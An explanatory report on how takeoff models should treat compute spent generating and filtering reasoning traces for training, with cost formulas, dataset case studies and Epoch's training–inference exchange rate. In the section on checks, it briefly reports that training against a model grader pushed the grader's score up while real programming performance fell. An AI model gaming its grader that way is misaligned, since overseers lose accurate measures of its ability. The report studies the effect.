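# Inference compute spent on making training data: how to represent it in AI takeoff models

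## Background: takeoff models and generated training data

A takeoff model is a set of equations for how fast AI capability grows once AI systems contribute to AI research. Economists and AI researchers use these models to work out whether progress would then speed up on its own, hold steady or fade. The inputs are what an AI developer pays for, mainly researchers and compute (the calculations its chips perform). Developers now use some of that compute to generate training data, and most takeoff models have no separate term for this use. Developers run an existing language model, collect its worked solutions, discard the poor ones and train the next model on the rest. A modeler therefore has to decide which variable this process changes.

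Several ways of classifying inference compute spent on making training data seem reasonable. It could count as training compute because it helped to build a model, or as inference compute because the chips did the same work as when they answer a customer's question. It could also count as data, since that is what it produced. If the next model is better for the same amount of training, an outside observer may well record an improvement in software. Takeoff models put these quantities in different places in their equations, so the choice can change the forecast.

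### Traces, filters and distillation

A reasoning trace is the steps a model writes on the way to an answer. In their survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) call it a trajectory and include any calls to outside tools and the final answer.

A filter removes traces that are useless for training. In mathematics and programming, the filter can be a simple program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Where no such check exists, developers use a second AI model as a judge or rely on human preferences. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) sketches a process for essays in which developers might generate many, put them through several rounds of editing, and keep only those that score highest for originality, insight and absence of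 detectable errors.

The acceptance rate, p, is the share of generated traces that pass. Generating the rejected traces also uses compute, and p can be well below one. *BroRL* (2025), a paper on training with many attempts per problem, reports a useful share of 41% with 16 attempts and 62% with 512.

Whether an attempt passes the filter depends on more than whether it is correct. One common training method scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. Gholipour and colleagues point out that if all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from them, despite the compute used to generate them. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, removed problems that their model already solved too often. The acceptance rate therefore depends on how well the problems match the model's ability, and a stronger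 model does not necessarily have a higher acceptance rate.

Developers then use the surviving traces to train a model in one of two ways. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, or on its own outputs that took more compute to produce. For example, if a model needs thousands of words of reasoning to solve a problem, a developer can train a successor to reach the same answer with far fewer. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces the traces itself. It makes a batch of attempts, the filter or some other scoring rule grades them, the grades determine how the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) change, and the updated model makes the next batch.

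### What changed in late 2024

Before reasoning models, training runs used most of their compute to pass over a fixed body of text and adjust the model's weights. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek followed with Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1. All three models relied on large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts, which Forethought reproduces, show that o1's score on a hard mathematics test rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used on each question.

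Unlike training on fixed text, this kind of training requires the developer to keep generating new traces, because each update changes the model and makes the existing traces out of date. In the earlier measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collect, generation takes roughly 70% to over 90% of the time of a training step. Their own measurements give 49%, or 58% when the model reasons at greater length. They attribute these lower figures to shorter responses. All of these figures are shares of clock time within one stage of training, so they are weak evidence about a developer's whole budget.

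Olmo 3 is the best-documented case of this. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured energy use across its development. During reinforcement learning, one set of chips ran the model to generate traces and another updated the weights. The second set was idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for traces. Generation used 87% of the energy in the training stages specific to the larger reasoning model, which has 32 billion weights.

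That 87% is a share of a small total, since those stages used about 98 megawatt-hours, compared with roughly 1,515 for the base model. But the developers had also generated training data separately, on a supercomputer, before the final runs began. Morrison and colleagues put the emissions from that work at 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs together. Olmo 3 therefore shows that generating training data can emit as much as the training runs that use it. However, it is a modest research project, and the largest developers do not publish comparable accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same proportions hold for them.

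### Four uses of compute

It helps to separate what the chips are doing:

- Training compute (T) updates the weights of the model being trained.
- Experiment compute (E) tests research ideas before a final training run.
- Research inference compute (K) runs AI systems that do research work, such as an agent that writes code for an engineer.
- Generation compute (G) produces and filters traces for training.

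K and G are easy to confuse because the same chips may run the same AI model for both, but they differ in where their output goes. The output of K, such as a coding agent's work, is research that, if it is good, improves the developer's methods for training models. The output of G goes into the data stock (D), the quality-weighted amount of training data available for the next model.

Publicly available figures do not separate the four. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold as a share of its research compute in six months. This is growth in K, but they found no data on the share of research spending that goes to K, and their list of variables has no separate entry for G.

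Denain and Wu (2026) split the compute used to generate training data between two categories in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They count reinforcement learning as part of the final run, allowing for how much inference it involves, but put the generation of synthetic data (data that AI models produce) in the remainder, along with experiments and unreleased models. A developer could therefore move the same work from the final run to the remainder by generating its traces in advance.

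### The simplest law of motion

Takeoff models usually centre on software progress. The level of software, A, doubles when the training compute needed for a given capability halves. Cunningham and colleagues give one measure of progress, the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The figure does not separate the effect of better methods from that of better data. In the equations here, A excludes better data, which is included in D instead.

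The simplest law of motion comes from the economist Charles Jones, who wrote it in 1995 for technology in general. The rate of progress depends on the research effort (R) and on the level already reached:

$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the amount by which A rises per year. The exponents are elasticities, meaning that each gives the percentage change in $\dot{A}$ when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If λ is 0.5, one per cent more research effort gives about half a per cent more progress per year. The exponent φ, which many papers write as 1 − β, is the elasticity for the level of software. It can be low because the easy discoveries come first, or high because good tools and past results make further discoveries easier.

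Whether growth accelerates depends on how φ compares with one. Percentage growth is the yearly gain divided by the level, so it stays constant only if the gain rises in proportion to the level. If research effort is fixed, A starts at 1, and software initially improves at a rate of one unit per year, the equation gives these times for each doubling.

| Elasticity φ | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
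|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 3.5 months |

When φ is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A only doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate halves and each doubling takes longer than the last. When φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When φ is 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in theory infinitely many doublings occur within 24 months. No real process does that. At some point a shortage of chips, data or something else would lower the elasticity and end the acceleration.

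For most technologies, φ seems to be low. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on industries from agriculture to semiconductors that puts it well below one, which is why steady progress in those industries has needed ever more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find φ below one, as long as only the stock of earlier discoveries feeds back into research.

AI adds another route. Better software raises capability (C), which is how able the current model is, and a more capable model speeds up software research. The strength of this core feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, which is added to φ. Suppose φ is 0.5, one per cent more A gives one per cent more C, and one per cent more C speeds up research by 0.3%. The total is 0.8, so growth still fades. If the model had left out a further path from better software to faster research, also worth 0.3, including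 it would raise the total to 1.1 and change the forecast from fading to accelerating growth.

Researchers call acceleration self-sustaining if it happens while outside inputs, such as human labour and total compute, stay fixed. A developer that grows faster because it keeps buying chips does not qualify. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. For it to be, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmark scores, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic engineers report a fourfold productivity boost from the company's Claude models, which is equivalent to about 9% per point, though Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported boost very likely too high. Because 9% is within a factor of two of the threshold and the inputs are so uncertain, a feedback loop missing from the model could matter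 even if it is only moderately strong.

### A new loop or an old input

One answer to the opening question is that generation compute is already part of total compute. A developer divides its chips between making traces and training on them, and both uses count toward the compute needed to produce the finished model. If a takeoff model already relates total compute to capability, that relation includes the benefit of generated data, and a separate term would count it twice. The benefit can also be double counted as software progress, since an analyst who infers A from the training compute that developers save will credit software with savings that came from better traces.

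Forethought gives a version of this answer for the case where good human text is running short and a developer pre-trains a new base model on filtered traces. It says the main direct effect is that pre-training can start scaling again. The compute spent generating data relieves the data shortage, and growth still comes from adding chips.

The other answer starts from the fact that an AI model produces this data. Unlike a text archive, a trace generator might improve as the models trained on its data improve. A more capable model can solve problems its predecessor could not, so the same number of chip-hours may yield better training data, which makes the next model more capable still. This feedback loop would not require anyone, human or AI, to discover a better training method. Takeoff models that contain only the core feedback loop would leave it out.

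Forethought also takes this possibility seriously, and says that repeated rounds of compute-intensive reasoning followed by distillation would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement. It cites as a precedent AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which trained on games against itself. Unlike most research and writing, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Forethought acknowledges that with language models the process might level off quickly, or might need rapidly growing models to absorb each round.

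The disagreement is partly about whether a chip-hour of generation yields larger gains as models improve. If the gain is about the same whatever the capability of the model generating the data, G behaves like any other compute, and a developer gains more only by using more of it. If the gain rises with capability, there is a feedback loop, though perhaps a weak one. Better models also run out of problems hard enough to teach them anything, which reduces the gain. Even if the loop is real, the estimates of software progress used in takeoff models could already include it, in which case modeling it separately would make the forecast worse.

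## What an accepted reasoning trace costs

The compute used to generate traces can be small or large compared with the compute used for training on them, depending mostly on the size of the generating model relative to the model it teaches and on how many traces fail the filter. Several steps of the pipeline affect the acceptance rate or use compute of their own.

### From problem to training example

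The developer starts with a large pool of questions from exams, forums and textbooks, often supplemented with model-written ones, and selects a smaller set worth answering. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 sources of programming questions and found a 17-point gap between models trained on the best and the worst. Using one or two good sources worked better than mixing sixteen.

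Developers also screen out easy questions. *MMVistaReason* (2026), which covers problems with images, describes running a small model four times on each problem and keeping only the problems it failed every time. Even with a small model, this screening can take substantial compute, because four attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters (weights) take more arithmetic than one equally long attempt by a model with 9 billion. The screen can also keep problems with wrong reference answers, because correct attempts at them are marked as failures.

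The generator then makes several attempts at each problem. Some repeat the same reasoning or hit the length limit, and on hard problems every attempt may fail. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports a correct trace of at most 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for 619 of 935 puzzle inputs from the training set of ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, but for only 4 of 113 from the evaluation set.

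Next comes the check, which takes one of four forms:

- **Exact answer.** Comparing final answers costs almost nothing, but it accepts traces that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.
- **Unit tests.** Good tests for code are often missing, and in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes having a model write test generators for thousands of contest problems. It threw out tests that correct programs failed and kept those that caught incorrect ones.
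- **Formal proof.** A model translates the reasoning into formal logic that a program can verify. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026), which started from 84,641 traces, 72.2% of the traces reaching this stage survived it. The translation is a further source of error.
- **Model grader.** The grader usually has a reference answer to hand. Graders without one are easier to fool. DeepSeek found that training against a model that scored helpfulness could push the score up while performance on programming contests fell.

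A correct trace can still be poor training material, so developers remove traces that repeat themselves, switch languages or duplicate others. Shortening long traces saves training compute but can make the trained model perform worse. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compared versions of the same training data for a model that carries out tasks on websites. The model completed 41.5% of tasks after training on full reasoning and 33.6% after training with the reasoning removed. It completed only 31.0% after training with each block of reasoning cut to 500 characters, perhaps because it learned to stop mid-thought.

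Finally, the developer trains the student to predict the surviving traces token by token.

### Counting operations

A model does roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and each token it generates. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, and DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. A trace of n tokens from a generator with $N_g$ active parameters therefore costs about $2N_g n$ operations. The developer has to generate 1/p traces on average to get one that passes:

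$$\text{cost of an accepted trace} \approx \frac{2N_g n}{p} + \text{checking}$$

Training costs about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model over the text and four to work out how each weight should change. One pass over the trace by a student with $N_s$ active parameters thus costs about $6N_s n$. Leaving the checks aside and dividing one cost by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{generation}}{\text{training}} \approx \frac{N_g}{3\,p\,N_s}$$

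The length of the trace cancels out.

| Generator compared with student | Acceptance rate p | Generation ÷ training |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Ten times larger | 0.25 | 13.3 |
| Same size | 0.01 | 33 |

An estimate based on the average acceptance rate can miss most of the compute a developer needs. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5 chance of being accepted on half the problems and a 0.01 chance on the other half. If the developer samples all the problems equally and keeps whatever passes, each accepted trace takes about four attempts, but nearly all the accepted traces come from the easier half. Getting one accepted trace for every problem takes an average of 51 attempts per trace. The second figure is the right one for a developer who wants the hard problems in the data.

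The formula leaves out several uses of compute, some of them large. A grader that reads every attempt in full adds about $2N_v n/p$ operations, where $N_v$ is its number of active parameters, so a grader as large as the generator doubles the total. The formula also omits screening problems and attending to earlier text, which takes more compute as the trace gets longer. It gives too low a figure if failed attempts are longer than successful ones, as when an attempt loops until something stops it.

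Finding a good recipe also takes compute. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, typically training a model on 31,600 examples in each. That adds up to over 30 million examples, compared with 1.2 million in the final dataset, though experiments could share traces. This is experiment compute (E), and it could easily exceed the generation compute for the final dataset.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data. If the developer needed the larger model anyway, using it as a teacher adds only the compute needed to run it. If the developer built it mainly to teach, leaving out its training compute would badly understate the compute spent on the data.

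A developer can save compute by not finishing traces that it would throw away. *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates only the first 100 tokens of each trace, uses them to estimate how hard the problem is, and drops the easy problems. For the rest, it generates the first 1,000 tokens, groups similar traces together, and finishes only a balanced sample. A model trained on 5,000 finished traces matched one trained on 89,000 from an early OpenThoughts dataset, and the paper reports a 53-fold speedup in preparing the data. If results like this hold up more widely, the number of tokens generated is a poor measure of the data stock.

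### From operations to dollars

Developers pay for chip time, and a chip does less arithmetic per hour when it generates text than when it trains. This is because it generates each trace one token at a time and has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each step, whereas in training it can process all the tokens of a trace together.

Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars by dividing by the chip's peak speed and its utilisation (the share of that peak it achieves), then multiplying by the hourly price. They assume utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and for supervised fine-tuning (the training on saved traces described above). For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix.

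Using the geometric midpoint of each range, an operation costs about 2.3 times as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training according to the main text's figures, and about 7.2 times as much according to the appendix's. If generation ran at those rates, the table's ratio of 1.33 would become 3.1 or 9.7 in dollars. Neither range measures generation alone, since reinforcement learning also includes weight updates and waiting.

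Measurements of clock time offer a rough check. In reinforcement learning, the same model generates the traces and trains on them, so if it trains once on every attempt, generation should need a third as many operations as training. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49% of the time in a training step, and the earlier measurements they collected start at around 70%. If training takes up the rest of the step, each operation takes about three times as long in generation as in training at 49%, and about seven times as long at 70%. Both ratios are close to the range that Denain and Wu's figures imply.

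These costs are falling. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a composite of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, and concludes that the marginal cost of high-quality traces is collapsing. The estimate is fragile. Averaging the same data another way gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one group of outliers. The estimate also holds the score fixed, but a developer trying to improve its best model needs traces that the model cannot already produce easily, which means harder problems, a lower acceptance rate or a stronger generator. Cheaper chips also cut the cost of training, so they do not change the ratio of trace costs to training costs.

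### Documented datasets

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train an early version of R1, had it attempt a large set of problems several times each, and kept the correct attempts. DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Adding about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, brought the dataset to 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens. DeepSeek trained R1 on this dataset for two to three passes, then used the same dataset to distil six smaller models.

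DeepSeek says that creating this data took about 5,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours it lists for R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero. At its assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each accepted reasoning trace cost between one and two cents. The operations in these traces were 1.7% of the most the chips could have done in 5,000 chip-hours. That percentage should roughly equal the acceptance rate multiplied by the utilisation, so utilisation of 5–20% would mean an acceptance rate of 8–34%. Utilisation cannot have been 1%, the bottom of the range in Denain and Wu's appendix, because DeepSeek would then have had to accept more traces than it generated.

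Training R1 on the data would have taken about 2,200 to 3,200 chip-hours at 25% utilisation, so generation used perhaps twice as much compute as training. A modeler who attributed all the generation to the smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, would find that generation used about 40 to 60 times as much compute as training. The ratio depends on how the generation is attributed, because seven models shared the data.

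OpenThoughts3, the dataset behind most of Guha and colleagues' results, is larger. It has 1.2 million traces, of which 850,000 are in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. QwQ-32B generated the traces, answering each question 16 times. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these traces beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by an average of 12.4 points across 12 benchmarks. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 53%, 15 points more than DeepSeek's model.

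This pipeline does not filter answers. Guha and colleagues generated twice as many answers as they needed, halved the set with various filters, and compared the models trained on the results. No filter brought a significant improvement over keeping everything, and in mathematics a random half did better than the half that a model had verified. With p equal to one, the formula puts generation compute at about 1.5 times that of a single training pass for the 7-billion-parameter student.

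A weak student can learn a method from a strong teacher's trace even if the final answer is wrong, but filtering matters when a model trains on its own traces. An unfiltered sample mostly shows the model what it already does, and the filter selects its better work. Self-training is also the case most relevant to a feedback loop, so a modeler should not assume p = 1 there.

*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that one pass over 100,000 OpenThoughts3 traces with a 32-billion-parameter student took about 20 hours on 16 chips, or 320 chip-hours. The teacher is the same size and every trace counts as accepted, so generation needs a third as many operations as training. With the two multipliers above, generation takes roughly 240 to 770 chip-hours, or between 0.4 and 2.3 cents per trace at Denain and Wu's prices. DeepSeek's figure falls in the same range.

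The ARC-AGI-2 pipeline has more explicit rules than most from 2026. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, a trace had to give the right grid, end naturally and contain no admission of giving up near its end. It could have at most 220,000 characters, at least 60% of its lines had to be unique, and it was rejected as a probable loop if it compressed too easily. The developers then kept only the shortest surviving trace for each input, or the two shortest for evaluation puzzles. This left 1,036 traces with 17 million tokens of reasoning in total. The median was about 12,000 tokens per trace overall, but over 38,000 for evaluation puzzles. Hard puzzles therefore took more tokens per attempt as well as more attempts.

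The first attempt used 37,201 training examples that had answers but no reasoning. A follow-up run of the same kind solved none of 9 test inputs, even though its training data included the puzzles those inputs came from.

Acceptance rates can be well above a few per cent, even for long tasks. *CUA-Gym* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, reports that about half of a strong teacher model's attempts succeeded, leaving 3,578 for training.

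### Saved traces and single-use attempts

The compute used to generate a saved trace is spread over every training pass by every model that uses it. DeepSeek trained seven models on its samples, for two to three passes each. For $m$ total passes by students of the same size, the ratio of generation compute to training compute becomes $N_g/(3\,p\,m\,N_s)$.

Reinforcement learning gets much less use out of each trace. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. It trained on each attempt once, then sampled new ones from the updated model. Unlike in distillation, failed attempts also contribute to training, because the method lowers the probability of attempts that score worse than the rest of their group. Still, the run took 101,000 chip-hours, twenty times as many as creating the saved dataset.

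Training a small model on saved traces can be a better use of compute than running reinforcement learning on it directly. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on smaller models, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the distilled versions did better. But someone has to train the teacher first, and the capability that distillation passes on came from reinforcement learning.

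Some developers now alternate reinforcement learning with training on filtered traces. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, calls reinforcement learning an expensive way to scale reasoning. The developers ran one stage of reinforcement learning, used the resulting model to generate about a million filtered traces, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those traces before a second stage. In a takeoff model, the filtered traces would add to the data stock (D) and remain available for later models. The attempts made during reinforcement learning would affect capability only through the model they update.

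### A strong generator or a cheap one

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can generate a few traces with a large model or many with a small one. If traces are equally long, the formula for compute per accepted trace implies that the small model yields more accepted traces whenever the ratio of its acceptance rate to the large model's exceeds the ratio of its size to the large model's.

Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, tested this with two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. They let the small model make three attempts for each one by the large model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model solved 11% more problems at the lower of two budgets and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. Its traces also had 7% more cases of wrong reasoning behind a right answer. Student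 models trained on these traces still did better than those trained on the large model's, and the large model learned more from the small model's traces than from its own.

These were school and competition problems with known answers, and the models are now old. Later work complicates the result. Guha and colleagues compared teachers at an equal number of traces rather than equal compute. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9 points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics, though R1 scored higher on several benchmarks, by 23% on one of them. The two have similar numbers of active parameters, so QwQ's advantage cannot come from producing more samples per dollar. But the smallest teacher, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was by far the worst. Its mathematics students averaged 30.6, compared with 44.2 for QwQ's. Neither a teacher's size nor its test scores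 reliably predict how well it teaches. Jin and colleagues instead propose choosing the teacher whose opening tokens are most predictable to the student before training.

The assumption of equal length also fails. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), two generators each produced nearly 90,000 correct traces on the same set of mathematics questions. Qwen3.5-397B averaged 3,427 tokens per trace and gpt-oss-120B averaged 1,166. Comparing generators by size alone would miss this threefold difference, which affects the compute needed both to generate the traces and to train on them.

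A pipeline can also combine small and large generators. *MMVistaReason* gives its hard problems first to a teacher with 9 billion parameters, then to ones with 27 and 122 billion, and ends up with 528,000 traces. This makes sense if acceptance rates differ sharply between problems. When the small model succeeds one time in ten, extra attempts take little compute, but when it never succeeds, only a more capable model can produce an accepted trace. If better models do make generation compute more productive, the effect is most likely to appear on the problems that the small model never solves.

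## Epoch's exchange rate between training and inference compute

A developer who has a small model make many attempts, instead of having a large model make a few, is substituting inference compute for training compute. Before reasoning models existed, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how much extra inference compute a model needs to match one trained with more compute. The estimates are in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten.

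The rate depends on the task. For most language tasks, Epoch expected 1–2 OOM more inference compute to save about 1 OOM of training compute, unless the task needs specific facts or a very narrow skill. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, 2–3 OOM more inference compute would save about 2 OOM of training compute. When a program can check answers with little compute and the model can make many attempts in parallel, 5–6 OOM more would save 3–4 OOM, though Epoch had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics. Conversely, a developer can cut inference compute by at least 1 OOM by using 1–2 OOM more training compute.

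These numbers are from July 2023, fourteen months before OpenAI announced o1. Villalobos and Atkinson considered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its steps, but didn't estimate its effect because they had little data and because developers at the time either used the technique or didn't, rather than varying how much of it to use. Reasoning models can vary this through the length of the trace, so the estimates omit the technique closest to current practice.

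### How they estimated it

Each technique has a setting, such as the number of attempts, that moves compute between training and inference. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted a curve for performance as a function of both kinds of compute, then looked for combinations of the two that gave equal performance.

The simplest setting is the size of the model relative to its training data. DeepMind researchers had found in 2022 that a model's error in predicting text, L, falls with both its number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, d. Since training compute (T) is about 6Nd and inference compute per token (I) is about 2N, their formula becomes

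$$L = L_0 + a\left(\frac{I}{2}\right)^{-\mu} + b\left(\frac{T}{3I}\right)^{-\nu}$$

where $L_0$, a, b, μ and ν are constants that the DeepMind researchers fitted to data. With their values, a developer can cut inference compute by about 0.7 OOM at the price of 1.2 OOM more training. More data shrinks the last term towards zero but leaves the middle one alone, so below a certain size no amount of data brings a model to the target.

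For search, they used the board game Hex. They trained agents that, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, examine possible continuations before each move, and varied how many positions the agents examined. In weak play, 1.6 OOM more inference replaced 1 OOM of training. In strong play, 1.1 OOM more inference replaced 1.6 OOM of training. Near perfect play, the tradeoff disappeared because larger networks could not reach that level without search.

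Pruning removes a model's least important weights. The version Epoch studied deletes 20% of the remaining weights, retrains the model and repeats. Getting down to a tenth of the weights takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. This was worthwhile for the largest image models in the data, where it saved 1 OOM of inference compute for about 0.7 OOM of training compute, but Epoch suspected that those models had overfitted and had more weights than they needed.

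The table gives the largest span of each exchange, counting only the region where the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1.

| Technique | Domain | Training span (OOM) | Inference span (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | Text prediction | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Search | Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning | Images | About 1 | About 1 |
| Many attempts, cheap checking | Programming | 3 | 6 |
| Many attempts, costly checking | Programming | 1 | 1.45 |

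### Why checking makes the difference

The last two rows are both for AlphaCode, which DeepMind built to solve contest programming problems. They differ in how many answers the developer can test.

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer. A program that runs every attempt against good tests will find it, so more attempts always help. But if testing is expensive and the developer can submit only ten answers, some method has to choose those ten. Extra attempts then bring in more wrong answers that look right, along with the occasional correct one. Past some point, further attempts add nothing because success is limited by how well the ten are chosen.

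The 6 OOM figure, for tasks where checking answers takes little compute, is weakly supported. Villalobos and Atkinson extended their fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and they say they have low confidence in the result. In data from Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, success levelled off with more attempts, even when one correct attempt was enough to count a problem as solved. Villalobos and Atkinson concede that the model behind their figure is invalid if AlphaCode's success would also level off with enough attempts.

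Most filters for reasoning traces take little compute, so generating mathematics and programming data falls on the favourable side of this divide, unlike generating essays. But the top of the range, six OOM, is impractical for a whole dataset because it means a million attempts per problem. If one attempt takes 10^15 operations, a budget of 10^24 operations covers only a thousand problems. OpenThoughts3 used 16 attempts per question, or 1.2 OOM.

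### Limited spans and the CES function

Spans are limited at one end because a model cannot make fewer than one attempt and a search cannot examine fewer than one position. At the other end, more compute stops helping, as with the plateau in AlphaCode's submissions. Combining techniques extends the span. In Hex, changing both the model's size and the amount of search gave nearly the sum of the two spans. Techniques that work through the same mechanism, such as pruning and training a smaller model, probably interfere with each other. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to reach 2–3 OOM on tasks whose answers cannot be checked easily.

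Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

$$C = \left(w\,T^{\rho} + (1-w)\,I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here w is the weight on training compute, and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is negative, a given output requires a minimum amount of each input, however much of the other is used, so the developer can trade one for the other only over a limited range. That range is the same at every scale. If T and I both rise tenfold, the developer has the same options with every quantity ten times larger.

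An earlier draft of the study considered a CES function and concluded that it might not capture the exchange well enough. The published results suggest that this is because the span of the exchange is not always constant. It is constant when model size is traded against data, and a CES function fits that case. In Hex, the span shrinks as play approaches perfection, and Villalobos and Atkinson suggest a logarithmic version of the function. With unlimited attempts at programming problems, the span widens, which calls for a hyperbolic curve. For a takeoff model, the choice of function matters more than the exchange rate itself, because the model has to run over many OOM of growth and a function that fits today could be badly wrong three OOM later.

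### A check with newer models

Ruiloba Portilla tested the exchange rate on recent models during a fellowship with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He grouped published benchmark runs by training compute and by the number of tokens the models generated, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. He then estimated how many tokens models at each level of training compute needed to reach a given score. To reach the reference score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million.

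He calls the difference 1.4 OOM, but the ratio of the two counts is 14.4, or 1.16 OOM. In the appendix, the 1.4 comes from the same token counts, so a difference in method does not explain the gap. It may be an error in converting a factor of 14 to OOM. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 1–2 OOM.

Other uncertainties are larger than the slip. Each group is half an OOM wide, so models in two groups labelled one OOM apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM. That alone would allow exchange rates from about 0.8 to 2.3. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, since a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which Ruiloba Portilla compares elsewhere, differ ninefold in training compute but only 1.4-fold in active parameters. If the same held for the GPQA groups, the gap in operations would be about 1.0 OOM. Training compute for most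 closed models is also an outside estimate.

The gpt-oss pair also shows how much the rate varies between tasks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. In every half-year of releases he examined, scores levelled off with enough tokens, though later releases generally levelled off at higher token counts.

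So the 2023 rule of thumb still roughly holds for reasoning models, at least on one benchmark. The check does not cover repeated sampling with a filter, the form of inference closest to generating traces. Ruiloba Portilla leaves that to future work.

### Two results that Epoch built on the exchange

The first concerns a developer's budget. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* begins with the coincidence that a year of OpenAI's inference took about as much compute as training a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Training a model at the time used on the order of 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token took about three times as much compute as generating one.

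A one-to-one exchange rate would explain this. Take a developer that spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. It could train with ten times more and run the model with ten times less, and users would notice no difference. The total would fall from 101 units to 20. In general, suppose that β OOM of training compute replaces α OOM of inference compute. A small shift between the two leaves the total unchanged only when $\alpha I = \beta T$, with I now standing for all the inference the model will ever do. The cheapest split thus puts this share into training:

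$$\frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If the exchange rate is one to one, the share is half. With the GPQA figures, the share is 54% at a rate of 1.16 and 58% at a rate of 1.4, so the mismatch makes little difference here. One kind of spending would be more than ten times the other only if the rate were above 10 or below 0.1.

The result holds only if the developer can still trade training compute against inference compute near its current allocation. If it has already shrunk its model as far as possible and the number of users keeps growing, inference will dominate its compute use and it can do little about it. Epoch AI also assumes that developers can predict demand, and sets aside memory limits and the falling price of compute.

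Generation compute (G) belongs with training when choosing a split, because the developer generates the traces once, however many people later use the model.

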